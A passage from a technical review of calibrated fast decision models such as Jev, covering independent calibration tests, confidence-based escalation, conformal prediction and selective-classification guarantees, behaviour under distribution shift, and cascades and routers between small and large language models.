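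TypeSafe calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (RLCD). Jev's size, architecture and training data are not public, and outsiders have had to infer how the method works. Zhang (2026), in *What Is RLCD?*, interprets it as an extension of reward modelling. Reward models are trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. In Zhang's interpretation, RLCD extends the comparison to whole lists of typed options and adds calibration.

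TypeSafe's launch tests are weak evidence for its calibration claim. The developer paddo points out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (2026) that the tests measured Jev's agreement with two language models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that TypeSafe had published no calibration curve. If both reference models make the same mistake, such a test counts that mistake as correct and the right answer as an error.

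### Competitors and open versions

Other developers released similar models within days. Kev, one of the first, adapts the open language model Qwen 3.5 in sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Roitman lists OpenJev-RLCD as the first open implementation of the training method.

Microsoft followed in October with Microsoft-Decision-1, at the same price as Jev. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a version of Qwen3.5-9B further trained for single-pass scoring. Microsoft reports that it had the highest accuracy on a set of 36 benchmarks and typically responds about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol. Smith notes that these claims had little independent confirmation, and that decision models can inherit mistakes from the larger models developers use to train or evaluate them.

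An early comparison suggests that much of Jev's advantage is in speed and price. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) scored 21 systems on 534 decisions, giving equal weight to intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. Jev came first with 75.4 points, just ahead of an open model based on Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 74.7. But two ordinary language models beat Jev on both intelligence and calibration. For calibration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 97 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90, against 83 for Jev. They ranked lower overall because a thousand decisions cost $0.59 with DeepSeek and $0.24 with Luna, but only $0.04 with Jev.

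### The reasons behind the number

In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the programmer Willison (2026) objects that a bare number doesn't show how the model reached it. If Jev marks a message as spam, nothing in its output shows which words were responsible. When he asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, it put Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last. He hopes nobody will use it to rank job applicants, because the score could conceal all kinds of bias.

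An ordinary language model can at least offer an explanation, though Willison concedes there is no guarantee the explanation is accurate. Calibration doesn't answer his objection either. If a company's managers have unfairly rejected applicants from one town, a model that predicts their decisions well will be calibrated against the company's records but just as unfair. The low price makes it practical to check for this bias by submitting thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in a name or an address and seeing whether the number changes.

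### Independent tests of Jev

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large outside test of the model, with 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. Across all the Choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, which supports TypeSafe's claim. The average of the ECEs for each dataset was worse, at 0.061. The overall figure was lower because a few very large datasets, on which the model was well calibrated, dominated it.

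Jev's calibration was worst where its accuracy was lowest. It was right 58.5 percent of the time on a set of messages labelled by emotion, with an ECE of 0.279, and 64 percent of the time on logical inference in 18 mostly African languages, with an ECE of 0.165. Nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. This is a problem for a gate because a company most needs reliable confidence on the tasks its fast component does badly.

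The dataset closest to a support desk is Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev chose the right category for 79.7 percent of the messages, and for 96.3 percent of the half it was most confident about, so its confidence would be useful for deciding which messages to hand over to slower reasoning. Its probabilities were less dependable. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44 percent of the time. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

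Yes-or-no questions need their own thresholds. Jev's probabilities for single statements tended to be too low. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught only half of the attempts to smuggle instructions into a prompt, even though its AUROC for that task was 0.98. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many rare labels at once, the probabilities were too high, averaging 0.21 for labels that applied 4 percent of the time. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75 for finding unfair clauses in terms of service. It didn't help with clauses that are void under German law, because Jev couldn't separate those from valid ones well enough.

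The comparison with ordinary models raises doubts about how much RLCD contributes. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B with thinking mode off and read the probabilities of its possible answers after a single forward pass. Its ECE averaged 0.075 across the datasets, against 0.074 for Jev, and it was 94.5 percent accurate on the half of its Banking77 answers it was most confident about. The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B did far worse, averaging 0.184. A company with access to a good open model may therefore get similar confidence estimates without a special decision model, though perhaps at a higher running cost.

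Jev's accuracy and calibration on well-known English tests may also overstate how well it performs on new material. On the MMLU exam, it did better on subjects that require calculation (94.3 percent) than on the others (91.3 percent), which is strange for a model that can't write out a calculation. Both open models showed the opposite pattern. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that MMLU questions were in Jev's training data.

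In medicine, Jev's better calibration gave it no advantage in choosing which answers to trust. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.063 for Jev on exam questions, compared with 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. But when each model kept only its most confident answers, GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate as Jev at a similar share of questions kept. On complex diagnostic cases, Jev's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol.

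An "I don't know" option was also unreliable there. It was the correct answer to 162 of the exam questions, but Jev chose it for only 10.5 percent of them, and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6 percent. In Deußer's tests, by contrast, Jev recognised 77.6 percent of the requests that fitted none of the 150 topics in CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. Models seem to detect an unfamiliar topic much more easily than a familiar kind of question that they can't answer. A support desk could reasonably use a "none of these" queue for off-topic messages, but shouldn't expect it to catch difficult tickets.

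### Accuracy is a poor guide to useful confidence

Bailo tested nine decision models on choices from the video game Doom, such as whether to attack an enemy, collect an item or open a door. The models had no training on the task, and an answer counted as right if it matched the choice of a rule-based program. Five of the models had similar accuracy on 600 questions, but their confidence differed greatly in quality:

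| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC within one type of situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Clef-Flash, the best-calibrated of the five, ranked only third by AUROC. The two most accurate ranked last, which matters because most buyers would look at accuracy first.

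Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30 percent of decisions to a reasoning model that was right 69 percent of the time on its own. With the base version of Laya, accuracy rose from 56 to 75 percent. A perfect gate that escalated only Laya's mistakes would have reached 76 percent. Escalating by confidence beat escalating at random by 15 percentage points for this model, but gave no gain over random for Kev 9B or Strands Decider. Across the zero-shot models, a model's AUROC strongly predicted its gain over random escalation.

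The 0.15 gain is somewhat too high, because it comes from the same questions used to pick the best model and escalation rate. When Bailo made those choices on half of the games and measured the gain on the other half, it was 0.13. The order of the options also raised the gain, since the correct one came first in 41 percent of the questions. With the options shuffled, the gain on held-out games fell to 0.08, and the combined system was slightly less accurate than the reasoning model alone. Confidence-based escalation therefore beat random escalation, but there is only weak evidence that the combined system is better than the reasoning model alone.

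The last column of the table shows why Laya's confidence was useful. Laya had high confidence in fights, where it was right 98 percent of the time, and low confidence when it should have headed for the exit, which it never did. Within one type of situation, though, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out its errors. Confidence that differed only between types of situation was good enough in Doom, because accuracy also varied so much between them. At a support desk where the classifier is about equally accurate on every queue, the same kind of confidence would be almost useless.

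The slower model also has to add something the fast model lacks. Without reasoning, the larger model tended to choose collecting items, as the small models did, and the gain over random escalation fell from 0.15 to 0.07. A small model trained on the game was right 86 percent of the time, and passing 30 percent of its decisions to the weaker reasoner lowered that to 84 percent. These figures also assume the reasoner has unlimited time, which a player in a running game doesn't have.

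### The list of options

*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) found that the number of options a model must choose from can affect its accuracy more than the model's size. The smallest Kev model sorted 69.0 percent of CLINC150 requests correctly when choosing among 150 topics and 95.4 percent when choosing among five. A Kev model five times larger reached only 80.0 percent with the full list.

However, each short list contained the right answer, along with topics the model was unlikely to confuse with it. A real system needs an earlier step to draw up the list, and that step can leave the right answer out. Li and Chen estimate overall accuracy by multiplying the share of lists that include the right answer by the accuracy on those lists. With lists as helpful as those in their experiment, the earlier step would have to include the right answer at least 72 percent of the time (0.690/0.954) to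 match the accuracy achieved with the full list.

Sorting questions in stages can also lower accuracy. When the researchers grouped 50 types of question into broad classes and had the model choose a class first, accuracy fell from 36.8 to 27.0 percent, because the second stage left the model with the hardest distinctions. Merging near-duplicate options worked better, as long as it was done after the model had answered. A company that no longer needs separate queues for refunds and billing would do better to keep both options in the question and combine them afterwards.

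Wording had an equally large effect on another model, Open-Jev-2B. With the same 15 options, its accuracy ranged from 45.4 to 71.4 percent depending on the question's phrasing, while shuffling the options changed it by at most 0.6 points. The best phrasing differed between model families, so a company can't simply copy a phrasing that worked for a different family.

### Asking again or asking a larger model

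Asking the same decision model a second time adds little, even with a shorter list. Suppose the model first gives billing a probability of 0.76, account access 0.17, and the other two queues 0.06 and 0.01. If the company asks again with only billing and account access, dividing their probabilities by their sum gives 0.82 and 0.18, so the model should choose billing again. Li and Chen used this calculation to predict accuracy on shorter lists without running the model again. Their predictions were usually within about four percentage points of the actual accuracy, and for one family of models they were exact on lists chosen without reference to the model's first answer.

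The prediction works for the options' ranking but not for their probabilities. Predicting accuracy from only the top-ranked option gave an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 21 points when the researchers used the probabilities. A company that changes its list of queues can therefore keep relying on the ranking, but it needs to set its confidence threshold again.

Repeating the question with the options in a different order was no better for accuracy, and averaging 16 such passes raised it by only 1.2 points overall. Averaging did improve calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.09 to 0.03 after two passes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) likewise found that voting over reordered questions corrected few of Jev's errors, and that agreement between the votes can't reveal an error they all share. Reordering also caused the model to lose many more of its initially correct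 answers than repeating the identical question did, a weakness that plain repetition missed.

A larger model can do better than repeated passes of a small one because it has information that the small one lacks. On the MMLU exam, the smallest Kev model reached 46.0 percent after 32 passes, while the 4-billion-parameter version reached 72.4 percent in one. Li and Chen also compared the two approaches on CLINC150, measuring compute in passes of the smallest model. Sending the requests with the lowest confidence to the larger model gave 68.4 percent accuracy with compute equal to 1.28 passes, while the best method of asking again gave 66.8 percent with 1.44.

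How much escalation helps depends on the accuracy gap between the two models and on the quality of the gate. There was almost nothing to gain on a dataset where the smallest model was 99.2 percent accurate and the largest 99.4. Where the gap was wide, escalating cases based on the Kev models' confidence beat random escalation by 2.0 to 7.2 points on all five additional datasets. Another model family, decider, did not beat random escalation on every dataset. Li and Chen therefore advise checking the gate separately for each model and each kind of data before deploying a cascade.

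## Can an error rate be guaranteed?

An engineer can guarantee an upper limit on a fast component's error rate, but the limit holds only on average, and only while new cases resemble the labelled ones used to set it. Anyone who calls a component "reliable enough" should therefore state the limit, how sure the engineer is of it, and which cases it covers.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a classifier gets every one of n test cases right. Its true error rate b may still be above zero, because it would get n independent cases right with probability (1 − b)^n. The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the b that solves

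(1 − b)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is roughly 3/n. After 300 tickets without an error, the company can claim an error rate below 1 percent. To claim fewer than 1 error in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 error-free tickets. If the test contains a single error, it needs about 47,000 tickets.

This total includes only tickets that the gate keeps. At one minute per ticket, checking 30,000 would take 500 hours. The tickets also have to be independent, because 30,000 copies of the same automatic notice would provide little more evidence than one.

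Rare, serious errors are much harder to rule out. If one ticket in 10,000 reports a data leak, a test of 30,000 tickets will contain about three such reports. Even if the classifier catches all three, the same formula with n = 3 only shows that it misses fewer than 63 percent of them.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Classifier B, from the earlier example, made 15 errors on the 750 tickets it was most confident about, a rate of 2 percent. Allowing for chance, the upper limit on its true error rate for such tickets is about 3.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But that limit is valid only if the company chose the confidence threshold before seeing the results. If the company tried many thresholds and picked the one that looked best, it may have picked one that did well by chance.

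Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this. The engineer chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee will fail. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Sort m labelled cases by the classifier's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the n cases above it and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit b on the error rate, allowing each step of the search only an equal share of δ.
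4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, for about log₂ m steps.

The limit in step 3 is the b that solves

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / log₂ m

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and log₂ m is rounded up. With 1,000 tickets there are ten steps, so a δ of 5 percent leaves 0.5 percent for each. B's limit then rises from 3.1 to about 3.7 percent, which is the price of searching for the threshold.

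Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5 percent of the images. They used roughly 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, and set δ to 0.1 percent.

| Target error rate | Share of images kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
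| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score reduces coverage or, as with classifier A, leaves the procedure with a limit well above the target.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and the size of the set can serve as the gate. With 999 old tickets and a target of at most 5 percent misses, the support desk would do the following:

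1. Run the classifier on 999 labelled tickets that it did not see in training.
2. Give each ticket a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct queue.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th. Call it s.
4. For a new ticket, keep every queue for which 1 minus the probability is at most s.
5. If one queue remains, send the ticket there. Otherwise escalate it.

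The position in step 3 is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of old tickets and α is the target miss rate. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the new ticket comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 950 is at least 95 percent. This holds even for a badly calibrated classifier, because the argument uses only the ranking of the scores.

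Suppose s is 0.85, so a queue needs a probability of at least 0.15 to stay in the set. For the ticket with probabilities of 0.76, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.01, billing and account access both stay, so the ticket goes to the slow component. If s were 0.80, only billing would stay and the classifier's answer would stand.

The locked-out customer's ticket has probabilities of 0.45 for billing and 0.41 for account access, so it is escalated too. It belongs in security, but security has a probability of at most 0.14 and is not in the set. A slow component that chose only from the set would still get it wrong.

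The 5 percent is a share of all tickets, and the error rate among the tickets the classifier keeps can be much higher. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its errors make up 2 percent of all questions but 20 percent of the answers it gave. A company that plans to leave kept tickets unchecked should care more about the error rate among those tickets, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits.

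### A robot that asks for help

A robot planner called KnowNo was the first well-known use of conformal prediction to decide when a language model should hand over. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option's letter a probability in a single pass. If more than one option passes the conformal threshold, the robot asks a person to choose.

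The researchers calibrated the system on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also set a slightly stricter threshold than the basic method requires. The basic guarantee holds only on average across all the calibration sets they might have drawn, and they wanted 99 percent confidence that it held for the one they had.

In an office kitchen, with the target set at 85 percent, the robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67 percent of trials. It completed only 76 percent of the tasks, which is below the target because a correct plan can still fail if the arm doesn't pick up the object, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is correct and that the person gives the right answer.

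When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the system still met its target but asked for help 86 percent of the time. A conformal gate can compensate for a weak fast component, but the company then pays for the slow component to handle most decisions.

### Guarantees for language-model cascades

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies the same rule to a small and a large language model. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an option's score is 1 minus its share of the answers. If the small model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, the scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, only A scores below it, so the cascade accepts A. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, B falls below it too, and the question goes to the large model.

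Dou and colleagues prove that if a cascade has K models, each calibrated to a miss rate of α, it accepts a wrong answer on at most a fraction Kα of all questions. With two models and a miss rate of 10 percent, the limit is 20 percent. In tests of this setting on eight sets of questions, two Llama models produced answer sets that missed the right option at most 13 percent of the time.

But the limit doesn't cover questions on which the large model is also left with several options. The cascade still has to answer these, so it picks the most frequent answer. On the MMLU exam at the 10 percent setting, the Llama pair got only 75.1 percent of all questions right. A user could easily mistake the 10 percent budget for a limit on all errors. On two harder exams, the small model's sets always included the right answer, but they usually contained every option, and the small model settled no questions.

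Sun and colleagues divide one error budget among three models and check each model's share on separate data. If any model exceeds its share, the company uses a fallback policy it has chosen in advance. Checking each share also lets the company identify which model is at fault. However, their main results use a total budget of 0.45, which is too loose for almost any real use because it would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers on 45 percent of all questions.

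### Averages and rare groups

A conformal guarantee can hold for all tickets taken together and fail completely for one type. If 4 percent of tickets belong in the security queue, the classifier could leave security out of the set for all of them and still meet a 5 percent error target. Dou and colleagues note that a guarantee for each case is impossible without further assumptions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of debating models should refer a question to a person, and it also offers no guarantee for individual cases or subgroups.

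The company can protect known groups by setting a separate threshold for each queue, based on old tickets that belonged there. With a 5 percent target, the formula requires at least 19 tickets per queue, and a queue with fewer has to stay in every set. With a 0.1 percent target, it requires at least 999. If security tickets are 4 percent of the total, the company would have to label about 25,000 tickets to find that many. Separate thresholds also don't protect a group that nobody has thought to define.

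### Long tasks

An agent that takes 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of keeping the right option, keeps it at every step only 36 percent of the time if its errors are independent. In practice, the errors often aren't independent, because each action changes what the agent faces next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that applying conformal prediction separately at each step therefore gives no guarantee for the task as a whole.

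Ren and colleagues solve this by treating each complete task as one calibration case. For each task, they take the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and they use these values to set a single threshold for all steps. A task passes only if its lowest-probability correct step meets the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

In a test of this method, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot planned the whole task correctly in 76 percent of trials, compared with 41 percent without help. But it asked for help at 58 percent of steps, and at least once in 92 percent of trials. Longer tasks have more steps, so the worst step will usually be worse, and a robot with the same planner would probably need even more help.

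### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) showed how quickly a model's confidence can become less reliable when this assumption fails. The study applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test photographs at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median calibration error across the distortions from 0.127 to 0.049, but the error was at least 0.180 on the worst quarter of them. On advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

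Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better on the photographs, with an error of 0.110 at the same upper quartile. Five networks gave most of the benefit but still needed five times the computation of one. Most of the methods tested gave confident answers on data from outside all the known classes, such as images of other symbols shown to a network trained on handwritten digits.

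Newer models do not all behave this way. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models were often underconfident on ordinary photographs, and that their calibration improved under shift. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the underconfidence. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the models detect the shift. If an engineer had first corrected the underconfidence on ordinary photographs, the same shift would probably have made the models overconfident.

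*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help under heavy cloud, where it changed one model's calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403. Results on language models are somewhat better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method on maths problems in languages other than those used to fit it. The method's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities, but its formal guarantee no longer applied.

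The guarantee can fail even when the models and questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature and the numerical precision at which the models ran. With a target of 90 percent on a hard multiple-choice exam, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When they didn't match, the average fell to 63.9 percent, and to 50.8 percent for the worst choice of calibration settings. The effect was much smaller on some other datasets.

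This could happen with the billing ticket. At a temperature of 1, account access has a probability of 0.17 and stays in the set. If someone lowers the temperature to 0.5, that probability drops to 0.05 and only billing remains in the set, so the ticket is no longer escalated. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the guarantee in nearly all cases by calibrating under all 12 combinations of settings and using the most cautious threshold. This made the sets larger, so a support desk would escalate more tickets. A company that can keep its settings fixed would do better to calibrate for those settings and recalibrate whenever it changes them.

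### Keeping a guarantee up to date

The most direct repair for a shift is to label a fresh sample and calculate the threshold again. Online conformal methods do this continuously. A simple version adjusts the threshold s after each labelled case:

new s = s + η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the right option was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each miss raises s by 0.0095 and each success lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one case in 20 is a miss, even if the distribution has changed. But this holds only over the long run, so the system can miss far too often for a week after a product launch and less often later.

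Online methods also need to know the right answers. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with feedback that arrives late or is lost because the system can't keep track of every open case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with systems that get the right answer only for cases they send to an expert, so they can't check the model's answers they accept. Its algorithm therefore estimates the model's reliability pessimistically, so it consults the expert more while evidence is scarce, and weighs this against the length of the expert's queue.

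A support desk could have staff label a random sample of kept tickets. If they checked 100 a day and found no errors in a month, the 3/n rule would put the month's error rate below about 0.1 percent.

A novelty check can give an earlier warning because it needs no labels. Dou and colleagues treat an empty set, in which no option passes the threshold, as a sign that the question is unlike the calibration cases. But at the support desk, the set can't be empty if s is 0.85, because the highest of the four queue probabilities is always at least 0.25 and an option needs only 0.15 to stay in the set. And when a model is confident about something completely unfamiliar, as Ovadia's networks were, the set contains one option and the gate accepts it. The check therefore has to use something other than the classifier's probabilities, such as how far a ticket's activations are from those of earlier tickets.

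### When people can trust their intuition

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human experts. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had long documented intuitive errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who recognise infections in newborn babies have both, while people who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead don't, however experienced they are.

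Machines also need regularity, though less than people do. No classifier can predict what its input doesn't determine, but algorithms can use weak cues more consistently than people can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical rules beat human judges in about half, did equally well in nearly all the others and lost in only eight. In an irregular environment, a model may therefore be more accurate than people and still be wrong too often to work unsupervised. The methods in this section would show this as low coverage.

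Feedback matters just as much for a machine, and it can mislead in the same way. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. A support desk can make a similar mistake if it records the queue that closed a ticket as the correct one. When staff deal with whatever reaches them, misrouted tickets are recorded as successes. The classifier then learns to repeat its errors, and a conformal threshold calibrated on those records no longer guarantees the true error rate.

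Kahneman and Klein also conclude that an expert's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that looking at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it is safer. A machine's confidence is easier to check. A company can run a classifier on 30,000 old tickets in an afternoon and measure how well its confidence predicts its accuracy, which nobody could do with a fire commander. But Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of genuine expertise, and Ovadia's confident networks lacked that ability.

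## Does passing hard cases to a larger model pay?

Passing hard cases to a larger language model usually gives more right answers than spending the same budget on a single model. It is less certain to match the accuracy of using the larger model for every case. The results depend heavily on whether the gate finds cases that the larger model can fix, because many gates mainly find cases that are hard for every model.

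### From FrugalGPT to learned routers

FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, is an early cascade of language models. It sends a question to one model at a time, starting with an inexpensive one. A learned scorer rates each answer from the text of the question and the answer, and the cascade stops when the score passes a threshold. RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues published in 2024, is a router, like the one in ChatGPT. It is trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. One version predicts the chance that the large model would give the better answer, and uses the large model when that chance is high enough.

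Researchers have since proposed many more routers. Each usually beats its rivals in its own tests, but results are weaker when routers are compared on the same tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets. In one part of the test, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best router there averaged 71.9 percent correct, the best single model 68.0 percent, and one of the routers only 61.3 percent. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1 percent, so the good routers may have learned little more than which model suits which subject. A perfect router, which finds a model with the right answer whenever there is one, would have scored 91.6 percent.

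In the other part, the routers chose among 13 leading models of different prices. At best, the routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by 4 percent or matched it for 31.7 percent less money. But several did worse than GPT-5 alone, and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, though it had to choose from a different set of models.

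In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found hardly any difference among the leaders. The best averaged 77.01 percent, while a simple method that picks the model that did best on the most similar past questions averaged 76.95 percent. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) had already argued that this method is hard to beat.

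The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect one. Some of that gap could be luck, since a perfect router benefits whenever any of the models guesses right. But when Lu and colleagues judged each model by the majority of ten attempts on one benchmark, 93 percent of the gap remained. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn how good each model is overall, but not which one will get a particular question right. They suggest giving the router part of a model's answer. A cascade goes further by giving its gate the small model's whole answer.

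### Two models are usually enough

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of cascades. It used eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Of its nine confidence scores, five came directly from token probabilities and four from small predictors trained on past results. Bouchard left out repeated sampling because the extra answers would use up the savings.

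Bouchard used half of the questions to choose the best models and thresholds for each of 500 budgets, then measured accuracy on the other half. Bouchard repeated this for 50 random splits. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the score.

That baseline is the best single model the budget allows, which is often not the best model available. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and is right 70 percent of the time, a large one costs 10 cents and is right 90 percent of the time, and the company can spend an average of 5 cents per question. The best single model it can afford scores 70 percent. A cascade that runs the small model on every question could also send 40 percent of them to the large one, and would score 78 percent even if it chose them at random. So some of Bouchard's gain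 comes from mixing two models, and would remain even if the confidence score were useless.

Longer cascades added almost nothing. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. This was partly due to overfitting, as the search often chose three models because they did better on the tuning questions, but they lost that advantage on new ones. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the result, because even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, which favours the longer cascade, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

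### Where to set the thresholds

A cascade of three models has two thresholds, and the company has to decide how much of its budget to spend at each. Consider a case exactly at threshold *i*, where the gate could equally well keep the answer or escalate. Let p(i) be the chance that the current answer is right, q(i) the chance that the rest of the cascade would get it right, and c(i) the expected cost of continuing. Bouchard proves that at the best thresholds

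[q(i) − p(i)] / c(i) = λ

with the same λ at every threshold. In other words, the last dollar spent at each threshold should buy the same number of extra right answers.

Suppose escalating borderline tickets from the small model to the medium one gains three right answers per dollar, while escalating from the medium model to the large one gains only one. The company should lower the confidence threshold at the medium model, so that it escalates less, and raise the threshold at the small model, so that it escalates more. Moving $10 of spending from the second step to the first loses about 10 right answers and gains about 30. As the company moves more money, the gains at the small model shrink, and it should stop when both steps gain the same number of right answers per extra dollar.

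With only two models there is one threshold, and the condition becomes the expected-gain rule at the boundary, (q − p)L = c, with L = 1/λ. Poor thresholds can also satisfy the condition, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee the best ones. It still worked well as a guide in practice, where a search that moved escalations towards the threshold with the better rate came within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search when both were tested on new questions.

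### When confidence only tracks difficulty

A confidence score can be good at finding the small model's errors and still be a poor way to choose which cases to escalate. Suppose a company's small model sends 70 of 100 tickets to the right queue. A large model gets the same 70 right and fixes 15 of the 30 errors, but both models are wrong on the other 15. The company can send 20 tickets to the large model.

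One confidence score is low for 20 of the small model's errors, including all 15 that the large model can fix. Another is also low for 20 errors, but it tracks how hard a ticket is for any model, so those 20 include all 15 that both models get wrong and only 5 that the large model can fix.

| Gate | Errors fixed | Escalated, but both models wrong | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds fixable errors | 15 | 5 | 85 |
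| Tracks shared difficulty | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Random | 3 | 3 | 73 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.83 for the small model's errors, so an ordinary test of confidence would rate them equal. Bouchard's identity brings out the difference. For two models, the accuracy gained over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. A₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the large model's answers. The first term is 0.07 for both scores. For the score that finds fixable errors, A₂ is 0.58 and the second term is 0.01, so the gain is 6 points. For the score that tracks difficulty, A₂ is 0.97 and the second term is 0.06, so the gain is only 1 point.

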